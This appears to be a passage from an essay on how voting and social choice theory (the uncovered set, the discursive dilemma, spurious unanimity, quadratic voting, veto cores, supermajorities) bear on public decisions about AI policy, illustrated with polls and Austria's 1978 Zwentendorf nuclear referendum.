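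In 1980 the political scientist Nicholas Miller described the policies that such foresight might lead to. One policy *covers* another if it beats the other and also beats everything the other beats. The *uncovered set* consists of the policies that no other policy covers. In the example, (5, 6) covers (5, 1) because all three people prefer it. Any majority that would choose (5, 1) over some third policy would therefore also choose (5, 6) over the third policy. Politicians who look ahead have little reason to settle on a covered policy. In 1986 McKelvey showed that the uncovered set lies within a limited area around the centre of voters' favourites, which makes his earlier theorem much less alarming.

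Rules can also produce stability. Kenneth Shepsle, another political scientist, showed in 1979 that a legislature can reach a stable result if it considers one dimension at a time, for example by giving each to a separate committee. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then choose 5 for strictness and 4 for spending, the median on each scale. No proposal to change only one of these numbers could win a majority. But if a proposal could change both, (4, 5) would win with the votes of Ben and Chloe. The stability comes from the rule, so whoever writes the rule gains some of the power that the person setting the order would otherwise have.

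A third reply is that three voters are a poor model of a country. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that if millions of people's preferred policies are spread fairly evenly around a centre, only policies very close to a central one can beat it. Moving the country far from the centre would then take a long series of tiny steps, giving opponents plenty of time to notice.

These replies are stronger for legislatures than for referendums. Citizens voting in a series of referendums have no committees, and most won't work out what the next ballot will contain.

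### Whether opinion on AI falls along one line

None of this would matter much if people's views on every AI policy came from a single underlying attitude. Packages would then fall along one line, perhaps from loosest to strictest, and the median voter's favourite would win. In many countries, the left–right scale orders parties in roughly this way.

It doesn't seem to do so for AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said that AI is developing too quickly, a gap well beyond chance given margins of error of 4.3 and 4.7 points for the two groups (AP-NORC, 2026). Yet similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. Democrats put more weight on the environment, while Republicans put more on the economy and on competing with other countries. In the Politico poll, Trump's voters were also especially keen to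 keep the American lead.

Party averages can't settle the question, because opinion could divide along lines unrelated to party, most obviously fear of AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people who saw AI as risky preferred safety to innovation more strongly, whereas left–right ideology made little difference. Seeing AI as risky had less effect on people's views about who should write the rules or where the rules should apply. The preference for international rules was almost entirely confined to people who already favoured cooperation between countries.

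Differences between social groups also suggest that opinions on AI policy vary along more than one dimension. Respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs put less weight on safety than people with none of these advantages, but more weight on having governments write the rules. If opinions varied only from light to strict regulation, both preferences should have moved in the same direction.

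Opinion on AI therefore probably has at least two dimensions, one about the technology's dangers and another about rivalry and cooperation between countries. A vote covering both could be unstable in the way Plott and McKelvey describe, though no available poll shows that it would be.

A vote on domestic rules alone looks safer. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative, which made the standards a Condorcet winner among the options tested. Having no regulation lost every time, and differences between the parties were negligible. The institute's descriptions of the options may have favored the position it supports, as they probably did in its poll on Senate Bill 1047. The standards could also stop being a Condorcet winner if someone tied them to a second issue, such as export limits or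 a treaty with China.

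## Separating what people value from what they expect AI to do

Votes and polls on AI policy, however well designed, record what people want done. A claim about what a nation values needs more evidence, because people with the same values may vote on opposite sides if they expect AI to have different effects.

People with opposed values can also vote the same way. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagined a poor, traditional country that can have a free bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but they can't all get what they expect from it.

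Suppose 60% of a country votes to slow AI down, and the government announces that its people value safety above growth. A year later, new evidence convinces most of them that the chance of a disaster is 2% rather than 15%, and the majority for slowing down disappears, even though nobody's values have changed. The government was wrong to infer people's values from the vote alone, because the vote also depended on how likely they thought a disaster was.

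### Accepting the reasons but rejecting the policy

Asking people for their reasons as well as their preferred policies may produce inconsistent answers. For example, suppose everyone agrees that the country should pause AI development if advanced AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe and a national pause would lower that risk, and that it should not pause otherwise.

| Share of voters | P: serious risk | Q: a pause would lower it | Pause? |
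|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two thirds accept P, two thirds accept Q, and two thirds reject the pause. Each voter is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. American legal scholars first noticed it in courts. On a panel of three judges, two may find that a contract was valid and two may find that the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, while only one finds both.

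The conflict can be even sharper if a pause also requires that the country can bear its cost. Suppose each third of voters rejects a different one of the three claims. Every claim then passes by two to one, but all the voters oppose the pause. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, describe a similar case in which workers must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device.

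List and Pettit proved that other procedures have the same problem as majority voting. They considered procedures that turn individuals' yes-or-no judgments on connected claims into one set of judgments for the group, and set three conditions:

- The procedure works for every combination of consistent individual judgments. (Universal domain.)
- Everyone counts alike. (Anonymity.)
- Every claim counts alike, so two claims with the same supporters get the same verdict. (Systematicity.)

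No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete and consistent and include everything that follows logically from them.

The table shows why for three voters, one in each row. Two voters accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so the group must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because a group that rejects "P and Q are not both true" must accept that both are true, but it has rejected P. The proof is shorter for an even number of voters. If half accept "both P and Q" and half deny it, that claim and its denial have equal support, so they must get the same verdict.

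The usual solution is to give up systematicity and vote on only some of the claims. The country would adopt a pause if it voted on P and Q and deduced its policy from the results, but would reject one if it voted on the pause directly.

Voting on the reasons has an advantage if they are matters of fact. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each of 101 voters has a 60% chance of judging each claim correctly, independently of the other claim and the other voters. A majority accepts each claim about 98% of the time, so a vote on the reasons leads to the pause about 96% of the time. But a single voter accepts both claims only 36% of the time, so a direct vote on the pause almost always fails. A direct vote does better when the right answer is no, because it makes approval harder. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, found that voting on the reasons is always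 better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons, and usually better at reaching the right answer for any reason.

However, voting on the reasons can impose a pause that two thirds of citizens reject, and it gives power to whoever lists the reasons. If an organiser merged P and Q into one claim, "A pause would lower a serious risk of catastrophe", only a third of voters would accept it. P also involves a value judgement, since people who agree that the risk is 3% may disagree about whether that is serious. A direct vote therefore seems to us better evidence of what citizens want done, while a vote on the reasons is more useful for explaining the result.

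The dilemma may not arise in practice. If the people who doubt the risk also doubt that a pause would work, the last third in the table answers no to both questions. The majority then consistently accepts P, rejects Q and rejects the pause. Pollsters could check whether the dilemma arises by publishing how many people gave each combination of answers.

### Agreement that depends on conflicting forecasts

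Even a unanimous vote can be a poor guide to what people value. Suppose a country is split equally between a Reform bloc and a Tradition bloc, and it holds a referendum on whether to join a race to build powerful AI. Each bloc is 80% sure that its own values will prevail once such AI exists. Each gains 1 if its own values prevail, loses 2 if the other bloc's values prevail, and gets 0 if there is no race. Each therefore expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 from the race, so everyone votes for it.

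The two forecasts can't both be right. If *p* is the probability that Reform's values prevail, Reform can expect 3*p* − 2, which is above zero only when *p* is more than two thirds. Tradition can expect 1 − 3*p*, which is above zero only when *p* is less than one third. No shared probability makes the race good for both, and their expectations always add up to −1:

| Shared probability that Reform prevails | Reform expects | Tradition expects | Total |
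|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.4 | −1.4 | −1 |
| 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 20% | −1.4 | 0.4 | −1 |

Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives a government no reason to act. He doesn't conclude that the government should do the opposite. The bridge might still be a good idea, but everyone wanting it doesn't show that it is.

Agreement can still have value when people's forecasts differ. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives the example of a computer scientist who thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Success would bring a $10 million profit, and an investor who thinks the chance is 30% puts in $1 million in return for half of it. The deal suits them both at either forecast. The paper proposes that unanimous support should count only if everyone would still be in favour if they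 all shared some single forecast.

The AI race fails the test. It would pass if losing left either bloc worse off by 0.5 instead of 2, because both blocs would then expect to gain 0.25 at even odds. To apply the test, we need to know what each side would gain or lose in each case, but not what anyone predicts. Polls on AI rarely collect information about these gains and losses.

People may also agree on a voting rule for conflicting reasons. Supporters and opponents of a ban on superhuman AI might both accept a two-thirds rule because each side believes more than two thirds of the country agrees with it. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) uses a similar example to argue that unanimous support for a rule isn't enough to justify it.

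### Combining forecasts and values

Agreement is much easier to interpret when everyone has the same forecasts. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi assumed that each citizen gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by the probability of each outcome. He also assumed that society chooses in the same way and respects unanimous preferences, a requirement called the *Pareto principle*. He proved that society must then rank policies by a weighted sum of its citizens' utilities.

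The main idea of the proof is that if a coin toss decides between two policies, each citizen's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities under the two policies, and the same must be true for society. If society's expected utility is calculated from the citizens', this always holds only when it is a sum of theirs with fixed weights, perhaps plus a constant. For example, if Reform and Tradition agreed that the odds were even, each would expect −0.5 from the race, so the race would lose under any positive weights.

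Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, also discuss Amartya Sen's objection that Harsanyi's utilities come from people's choices between gambles, so they may reflect how cautious people are rather than how strongly they feel.

The theorem no longer holds if forecasts differ. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that combines its members' probabilities into one set, combines their values separately, and then picks the policy with the highest expected utility. They required the group to accept any probability on which all members agree, and never to choose a policy when everyone prefers another. They proved that the group can guarantee this only by always adopting the same member's probabilities.

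The AI race shows the conflict. The two blocs' probabilities average 50%. At that probability, the race has a negative expected value however the government weights the blocs' values. A government that averages forecasts must therefore refuse a race that every citizen supports.

In 1995 Mongin found a similar conflict without assuming that the group combines forecasts and values separately. To judge a policy, a government multiplies one probability by one value for each possible future. Adding up two citizens' calculations gives two products for each future. Those two products reduce to one for every policy only if the citizens share either their probabilities or their values. If they differ in both, a government with one consistent set of forecasts and values can't both respect all their agreements and give weight to each of them.

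A government could make no forecast of its own and add up the blocs' expectations as they stand. The total is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the government approves the race, even though it knows that the gains and losses will add up to −1 whoever wins. That seems a bad result to accept for the sake of respecting everyone's vote.

In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) instead weaken the Pareto principle, requiring society to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that society's values must then be a weighted combination of its citizens' values, and its forecasts a weighted combination of their forecasts. Society can therefore refuse the race without ignoring either bloc.

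A weakness of their solution is that people may agree on a probability only because each knows too little. Mongin illustrates this with balls drawn from an urn, and it could also happen with AI. Suppose a disaster occurs only if two safeguards both fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. One inspector privately finds that the first safeguard has failed, and another finds the same about the second. Each puts the chance of disaster at 10%, so their average is also 10%, but their findings together show that disaster is certain. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) treats such cases as an objection to following even agreed probabilities. The inspectors need to share their evidence as well as their estimates, which is one reason to let citizens hear the evidence before they vote.

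The difficulty remains when people are uncertain about the probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) considers people who each hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Even when everyone has the same range, a version of the Pareto principle still conflicts with taking everyone's values into account.

### When the majority is likely to be right

Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to trust the public's forecasts if voters judge independently and are more often right than wrong. If 101 such voters each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. At 45%, it is right only about 16% of the time.

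Voters may not be independent even if they never speak to one another. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), they usually share evidence, concepts and assumptions, which tend to push their errors in the same direction.

Suppose all 101 voters follow the same news coverage of AI, which is sound three quarters of the time and misleading the rest. Each voter has a 65% chance of being right when the coverage is sound and a 25% chance when it is misleading, or 55% overall. The majority is almost always right when the coverage is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading, so it is right about 75% of the time, compared with 84% if the voters' errors were independent. Adding a million voters wouldn't raise that figure above 75%.

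Voters may judge independently once the kind of coverage is fixed. But applying the theorem to each kind separately would also require them to be right more often than wrong under both, and under misleading coverage they are not. The encyclopedia article describes this as a general tension, because the more shared influences one holds fixed to make voters independent, the harder it is to assume that they remain competent in every case.

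We also don't know whether the public is better than a coin toss at forecasting AI, and the answer may vary from question to question. The theorem supports a majority's values only if some values are correct by a standard other than the vote. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) makes this point about appeals to the wisdom of crowds. Someone who says that crowds choose better values must already have a view of what "better" means.

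### Values from citizens, forecasts from experts

Under one proposal, citizens would say how much they care about each outcome, experts would estimate how likely each one is, and the government would combine the two. The citizen in the report's first example favours speed only if the chance of disaster is below about 9%. The experts' estimate of that chance would replace her own guess.

Separating values from expectations could make a large difference, because experts are much more optimistic than the public. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of adults. About half of the public was more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of experts. Pew interviewed the public in August 2024, so the gap may have changed.

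However, predicting a "positive effect" also involves a value judgment. Two people who expect the same number of lost jobs and new medicines may disagree about whether the result is positive. AI experts may also gain more from the technology than most people do.

Although the experts were optimistic about AI, similar shares of experts and the public wanted more control and regulation of it, according to the Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Replacing the public's forecasts with the experts' might therefore change little about support for regulation in general. It might matter more for a pause, where people have to weigh the benefits they would lose.

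Experts also disagree with one another. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) about the future of AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts expected much faster progress than the public but differed widely among themselves. The median expert expected significantly less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, and people working in industry and policy, so a government couldn't settle the dispute by choosing which profession to consult.

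More evidence about the speed of AI progress might not settle disagreements about what AI will do. From October 2025 to February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and its co-authors surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. The experts disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

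Estimates of catastrophic risk vary too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at about 1%, while experts put it at about 6%. If their estimates for AI alone were also about 1% and 6%, a citizen willing to accept a risk of up to 3% would favour developing AI quickly if they believed the superforecasters, and slowing down if they believed the experts.

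Long-range forecasts about AI have little track record yet. Bazir reports in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* that LEAP's experts gave a 32% chance that AI would be a millennium-defining technology by 2040, a figure no one can check for years. A government that relied on such forecasts would have to act before it knew how accurate they were.

Finding out what citizens value is also difficult. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, note that people can mean opposite things by the same value. For example, some Americans take "security" to mean gun control, while others take it to mean owning a gun. They also warn that a set of values built from everyone's answers may lead to different decisions than individuals' own values would.

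A government that averages its citizens' values can go against the majority even when everyone accepts the same forecast. Suppose 100 citizens all value faster AI at 10 if there is no disaster. Sixty value a disaster at −20 and 40 value it at −1,000, for an average of −412. If experts put the chance of disaster at 5%, speeding up has an expected value of 8.5 for each of the 60, but −11.1 when calculated from the average values. The government would therefore slow down against the wishes of 60% of its citizens. Harsanyi's theorem allows this because a sum includes how much the other 40 stand to lose, but it assumes that one person's −1,000 is comparable with another's −20.

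Using outside experts could also mean overruling every citizen. If experts thought Reform and Tradition equally likely to prevail, the government would have to reject the race that both blocs had voted for. Mongin's argument supports that decision, but an elected government might find it very hard to defend.

A more modest version would not choose between forecasts. Pollsters could ask people how high the risk of catastrophe would have to be before they wanted AI slowed down. Suppose 45% would want a slowdown at a risk of 1%, 65% at 5%, and 85% at 20%. If experts' estimates all lay between 5% and 20%, a majority would favour slowing down whichever expert was right. If some estimates were as low as 1%, a majority would favour slowing down on some forecasts but not on others, and the government would have to explain which experts it had relied on and why.

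## When a simple majority is not enough

A simple majority vote doesn't take into account how much each voter stands to gain or lose. If an AI policy makes 60 people better off by 1 unit each and another 40 worse off by 3 units each, it passes by 60 votes to 40 but leaves the group worse off by 60 units overall.

Critics also object that a simple majority can force a minority to live under the policies it fears most, and can make decisions that no later majority can undo. People have proposed a different voting rule to meet each objection.

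### Buying extra votes

Under *quadratic voting*, every voter gets the same budget of credits to spend across several issues. Casting *v* votes on one issue costs *v*² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. If each of the 60 winners buys one vote and each of the 40 losers buys three, the policy loses by 120 votes to 60. The 60-vote margin equals the net loss the policy would have caused.

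The cost is the square of the number of votes so that the price of each extra vote rises steadily. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 more and the third 5 more. If each vote is worth *b* credits to a voter, buying *v* votes gives her a net benefit of *bv* − *v*², which is greatest when *v* = *b*/2. Someone with three times as much at stake therefore buys three times as many votes. If every vote cost one credit, she would spend her whole budget on the issue she cared about most. If the total cost were the cube of the number of votes, someone with nine times as much at stake would buy only three times as many votes.

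Field evidence on the method is limited. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used it to rank more than 100 bills competing for money. Each member had 100 credits, and an equal-pay bill came first. In 2017, David Quarfoot and colleagues randomly gave survey respondents either credits or ordinary rating scales, and found that the credits showed more clearly what the most strongly motivated people wanted. Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues reported in 2021 that answers given with credits matched people's later donations to charity better than ordinary ratings did. None of these tests involved a binding public vote with an organised campaign on each side.

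A campaign could exploit quadratic voting by spreading credits across many people. One opponent who spends 100 credits gets ten votes, but a company that persuades 100 indifferent employees to spend one credit each gets 100 votes. Anyone who can register under several names gains the same advantage.

Equal credit budgets also measure how much a person cares about one issue compared with the others on the ballot, not how much she has at stake compared with her neighbour. A nurse worried about her rent, health and job has to divide her credits, while a hobbyist who cares only about AI can spend all of his on it.

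Few people treat AI as their main concern. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a set of slides with American polling up to March 2026, ranks AI 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year. Suppose all 39 were on one ballot, each voter had 100 credits, and the votes a person cast on an issue equalled the square root of the credits they spent on it. If 60 people who mildly favour faster AI spend one credit each on it, they get 60 votes. Ten people who dread faster AI and spend 81 credits each get nine votes each, and win with 90.

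Under quadratic voting, if AI were the only issue on the ballot, everyone would spend all 100 credits on it and get ten votes, which is equivalent to majority rule. The result therefore depends on which other issues are on the ballot, and it could change quickly while AI is rising among voters' priorities.

Asking people how concerned they are is a poor substitute for giving them a limited budget of credits to spend. In Blue Rose Research's poll of 6,594 people on 11 March, 56% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year, but only 52% were concerned about such a loss for any reason. Everyone in the first group should also be in the second. Mentioning AI seems to prompt worry that people don't otherwise report. Limited credits would at least make them choose between their worries.

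### Policies that a minority can block

Quadratic voting helps a minority only if its members spend enough to win. Another approach guarantees the minority a veto over some of the options. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study what they call *collective consent*. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones she approves. The rules then sort the options into those that society permits and those it rules out, and leave the final choice among the permitted ones to someone else, such as a parliament.

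The simplest such rule is an *approval threshold*, which permits every option that a fixed share of voters approve, such as half. Dong and colleagues prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option separately, treat voters alike, treat options alike if every voter values them equally, and never penalise an option for gaining approval. But with a threshold of half, a policy that 59% approve passes whether the other 41% find it slightly disappointing or think it the worst on the list.

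Their *Disapproval Veto Core* takes account of this difference. It builds on work by the economist Hervé Moulin from the early 1980s. A group can block an option if two things are true:

- Every member of the group disapproves of it.
- The share of the list that every member prefers to it is more than 1 minus the group's share of the electorate.

Take five AI policies and two united groups:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last | Approves |
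|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | Race | Light rules | Licensing | Pause | Ban | First three |
| 41% | Pause | Ban | Licensing | Light rules | Race | First three |

The 41% can block a policy if they prefer more than 59% of the list to it. They prefer four of the five policies (80%) to racing and three of the five (60%) to light rules, so they can block both. If they were exactly 40% of the electorate, they would have to prefer more than 60% of the list to a policy, so they could block only racing.

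The larger group can block an option if it prefers more than 41% of the list to that option, so it can block the ban and the pause. Only licensing remains. A simple majority vote would have chosen racing, the policy that 41% of citizens like least.

The minority has this power only if it is united. Suppose all of the 41% still disapprove of light rules, but half of them rank only racing below it and the other half rank only a ban below it. Then the only policies they all prefer to light rules are licensing and a pause, which make up 40% of the list, so light rules survives. Under an approval threshold, the result would be the same in both cases, because 59% approve of light rules in each.

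The organiser who draws up the list can weaken the veto by adding near-copies of a policy. Splitting racing into three versions, for example, makes the list seven policies long. The 41% now prefer only four of the seven (57%) to the best version of racing, so they can't block it. They can no longer block light rules either.

The rule can also permit options that hardly anyone approves, as long as their opponents are divided. The *Approval-Weighted Veto Core* addresses this by comparing the size of the blocking group with the number of people who approve the option, instead of with the whole electorate. The fewer supporters an option has, the easier it is to block. No option that more than half of voters disapprove of can survive, while small minorities gain little extra power:

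| Size of a united minority | Share of the list it can always block, Disapproval Veto Core | Same, approval-weighted version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 43% |
| 41% | 41% | 69% |
| 49% | 49% | 96% |

The drawback of this extra power, as Moulin showed, is that groups able to block a larger share of the options than their share of the electorate may between them block everything. That happens here if the 41% stop approving of licensing. They prefer two of the five policies to it, or 40%, which is too few to block it under the first rule. Under the weighted rule, they have 41/59, or 69%, of the power needed to block anything, so they only need to prefer more than 31% of the list. They therefore block licensing, the majority blocks the pause and the ban, and no policy is left that the country has consented to.

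Dong and colleagues tried the rules on five sets of data. One had people judging AI systems' answers to ethical questions, one came from surveys about political elections, and two drew on people's views about who should get a donated kidney and whom a self-driving car should spare. The table gives the number of elections in which each of the first two rules went wrong:

| Data | Elections | Half-approval threshold permits an option that the Disapproval Veto Core blocks | Disapproval Veto Core permits an option that under half approve |
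|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidneys | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

In the fifth set, which had 600 simulated elections, the threshold failed to protect a minority 115 times. The approval-weighted version made neither mistake in any of the five sets, as the proofs guarantee. However, of the 319 elections on AI answers, 175 had at least one answer that everyone approved, and in most of these the rule also let through answers that some people rejected. The researchers remove these extra answers with a further round of majority comparisons, which leaves almost a single option in the kidney data.

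None of these elections was about national policy, and the theory assumes that people vote honestly, which they might not do in a campaign. Under the Disapproval Veto Core, any group with just over a fifth of the vote can block one of five policies by ranking it last and disapproving of it. People who fear losing their jobs could block racing this way, and people who own shares in AI companies could block licensing.

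### Decisions that losers can't reverse

A party that loses a vote on taxes can win the next election and change them. This gives losers a good reason to accept the result, but only if the decision can be undone. Guggenberger and Offe (1984), in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* ("At the limits of majority democracy"), collected essays on this problem after years of West German disputes over nuclear power. In one chapter, *Technische Eingriffe in die Natur als Problem der politischen Ethik*, Spaemann (1984) discusses nuclear fission, genetic manipulation, and the state's responsibility for the side effects of both.

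Guggenberger, Offe and colleagues (1983) argue in *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte* that a majority vote establishes only what most people prefer for now, not what is right. Because the decision is provisional, the minority can accept it without giving up its own view. In their view, a majority's mandate is therefore limited in time and subject, and nobody may "change the world" with 51% of the vote. What the losers have at stake must never outweigh the civil peace that everyone gains by accepting majority decisions.

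One of the introduction's examples is Wyhl, a village on the Upper Rhine where the authorities planned a nuclear power station. Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich* reports that more than 28,000 demonstrators occupied the site in 1975. Local people feared that the plant would turn their region into another Ruhr, Germany's centre of heavy industry. They had always assumed that their region would remain habitable, and now officials were treating the possibility that it might not as one risk to weigh against others. According to Guggenberger and colleagues, even a risk of one in ten million could feel like an expulsion.

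That example also shows a weakness in the argument. Almost any new road or factory disrupts a way of life that somebody took for granted. Guggenberger and colleagues distinguish a minority's accustomed way of life from its privileges, but they give no test for telling them apart. A programmer whose high salary depends on AI spending could claim the same protection as a farmer beside a reactor.

Irreversibility is easier to test. In *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, Andrae (2017) distinguishes being able to repeal a law from being able to reverse its consequences. A parliament can abandon nuclear power, but the country still has to store the waste for thousands of years. Other consequences can be reversed in principle, but no government will pay the cost.

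AI policy could have consequences that are impossible or difficult to reverse. If a government lets a company publish a powerful model for anyone to download, a later government can withdraw the permission but can't retrieve the copies. If hospitals come to rely on AI and stop training some of their specialists, a later government could rebuild the profession, but it would take many years and a lot of money.

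In *The Limits of Legitimation*, Vobruba (2006) applies the argument to the European Union. He expects outvoted minorities to resist a decision if they think it irreversible, care about it much more than the majority does, or live together in one territory. He proposes requiring larger majorities for the basic steps in European integration, together with a right to leave. He also notices that supporters of integration tend to treat only a yes as final, so they can keep asking until they win.

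If some issues are exempted from majority voting, someone has to choose which ones, and if a majority chooses, the minority gains no new protection. The philosopher Hans Jonas considered whether averting a catastrophe might require a benevolent tyrant. *Democratic majority principle in trouble?*, a 2020 article on conflicts over sustainability, rejects that idea because a tyrant might rule arbitrarily, but leaves room for occasionally suspending majority rule on grounds of prudence. Offe wanted to keep majority rule but modify it, and suggested giving more decisions to regions and letting people vote on whether to settle a question by vote at all. In *Herausforderungen der Demokratie*, a review of Offe's later collection of essays, Chaloupek (2004) finds suggestions of the second kind vague and unconvincing.

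### The reactor that Austria built and never started

Austria came close to deciding an irreversible question about technology on a tiny majority. By 1978 its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, was complete. Both main parties had supported the project for years, but a protest movement had grown and the conservative People's Party no longer supported starting the plant. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, didn't want his party to take sole responsibility, so he called a referendum.

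On 5 November 1978, 1,606,308 people (50.47%) voted against starting the reactor and 1,576,839 (49.53%) voted for it. If 14,735 voters, fewer than one in 200, had switched from no to yes, the reactor would have opened. Turnout was 64.1%, so fewer than a third of eligible voters voted no.

Some voters may have been voting on Kreisky rather than the plant. According to the House of Austrian History's page *1974–1978*, People's Party members became especially active against the plant after he hinted that he might resign if he lost. Bayer thinks the deciding factor was that the party didn't ask its many pro-nuclear supporters to vote yes, so large numbers stayed at home. Kreisky didn't resign, and six months later his party won its best result since the war.

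The vote also divided the country by region. In Vorarlberg, in the far west, 84.4% voted no, while in Burgenland, in the east, 59.8% voted yes. People in Vorarlberg had already opposed a planned Swiss reactor near the border. If the yes side had won, opponents in Vorarlberg would have been the kind of concentrated, strongly opposed minority that Vobruba expects to resist.

After a referendum decided by less than one percentage point, parliament unanimously banned nuclear power in December 1978. Both main parties said that reversing the ban would take another referendum. The Social Democrats later added that they would call one only if more than a simple majority in parliament supported it, so a similarly narrow majority couldn't lift the ban.

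Supporters of the plant kept trying to get it started. Its owners had preserved it, and public opinion moved in its favour. In March 1985 the Social Democrats tried and failed to arrange a second referendum. The same month, the owners agreed to wind up the company, which began selling the fuel and other parts. The total cost was 14 billion schillings, or about a billion euros. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986 there was no realistic prospect of starting the reactor.

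A yes vote would have created radioactive waste that no later vote could remove. The no vote could be reversed for several years, but this became harder as the owners sold equipment and trained staff found other jobs. The case supports the idea that a narrow majority should choose the option that is easier to reverse, but also shows that this option may not stay reversible for long.

### Requiring more than half

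The usual protection against irreversible decisions is a *supermajority*, a required share of votes above one half. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that the right share depends on two costs. The more people who must agree, the less often a citizen suffers from a decision she opposed, but the more time and bargaining each decision takes. With invented numbers for a high-stakes issue, the costs might look like this:

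| Required share | Harm from unwanted decisions | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 67% | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| 90% | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

A two-thirds rule has the lowest total. On a minor issue, with a tenth of the harm, the first two rows would total 15 and 22.5, so a simple majority would be better.

The political scientist Douglas Rae objected in 1969 that a citizen can also lose when a proposal fails. If 60% want a law against pollution and a two-thirds rule blocks it, those 60% have to live with the pollution. His work led to the Rae-Taylor theorem, which supports a simple majority when everyone has the same amount at stake.

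Both arguments fit into one formula. Suppose each person who suffers an unwanted change loses *k* times as much as each person who misses out on a wanted one. If a share *p* of voters want the change, its opponents lose *k*(1 − *p*) when it is adopted, and its supporters lose *p* when it is rejected. Adopting it is better when *p* is more than *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is one half if *k* is 1 and two thirds if *k* is 2. The policy that gave 60 people a gain of 1 and 40 people a loss of 3 has a *k* of 3, so it should have needed more than 75% of the vote.

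A two-thirds rule therefore makes sense if an unwanted change is about twice as bad as an unwanted delay. If delay is twice as bad, then by the same formula just over a third of voters should be enough to bring the change about. Supermajority rules always favour the status quo, even when delay is worse, so they break May's condition that both options count alike. They also give a determined minority bargaining power. If 60% support a law and it needs two thirds, the next 7% can ask for a great deal in return for their votes.

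### Which side needs two thirds

A supermajority rule works only if people agree on what happens when neither side reaches the required share, and on AI they often don't. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 64% wanted either no superhuman AI at all or none before someone had shown that people could control it safely. If restricting development requires two thirds, the restriction narrowly fails and development goes ahead. Development stops if two thirds must instead approve it, because at most 36% would. The same answers lead to opposite national positions, as would any level of support for restriction between one third and two thirds.

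A result is safer when one side wins more than two-thirds of the vote. The side favouring limits took 73% of the votes in the American data centre measures of 2026, so it would have won whether a two-thirds majority was needed to adopt limits or to reject them. No option in the Swedish nuclear referendum came close to two-thirds.

The status quo could mean the current law or the current state of the world, and for AI the two conflict. In most countries a company needs no permit to train a more powerful AI system, so under current law companies would go on building more capable systems, which would change the world. Preventing that would require changing the law. Zwentendorf had a similar ambiguity. The ballot asked voters to approve a law to start the reactor, so the legal default was that it stayed off. A supporter of the plant could argue that leaving it idle was the real change, because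 the country had planned and paid for it.

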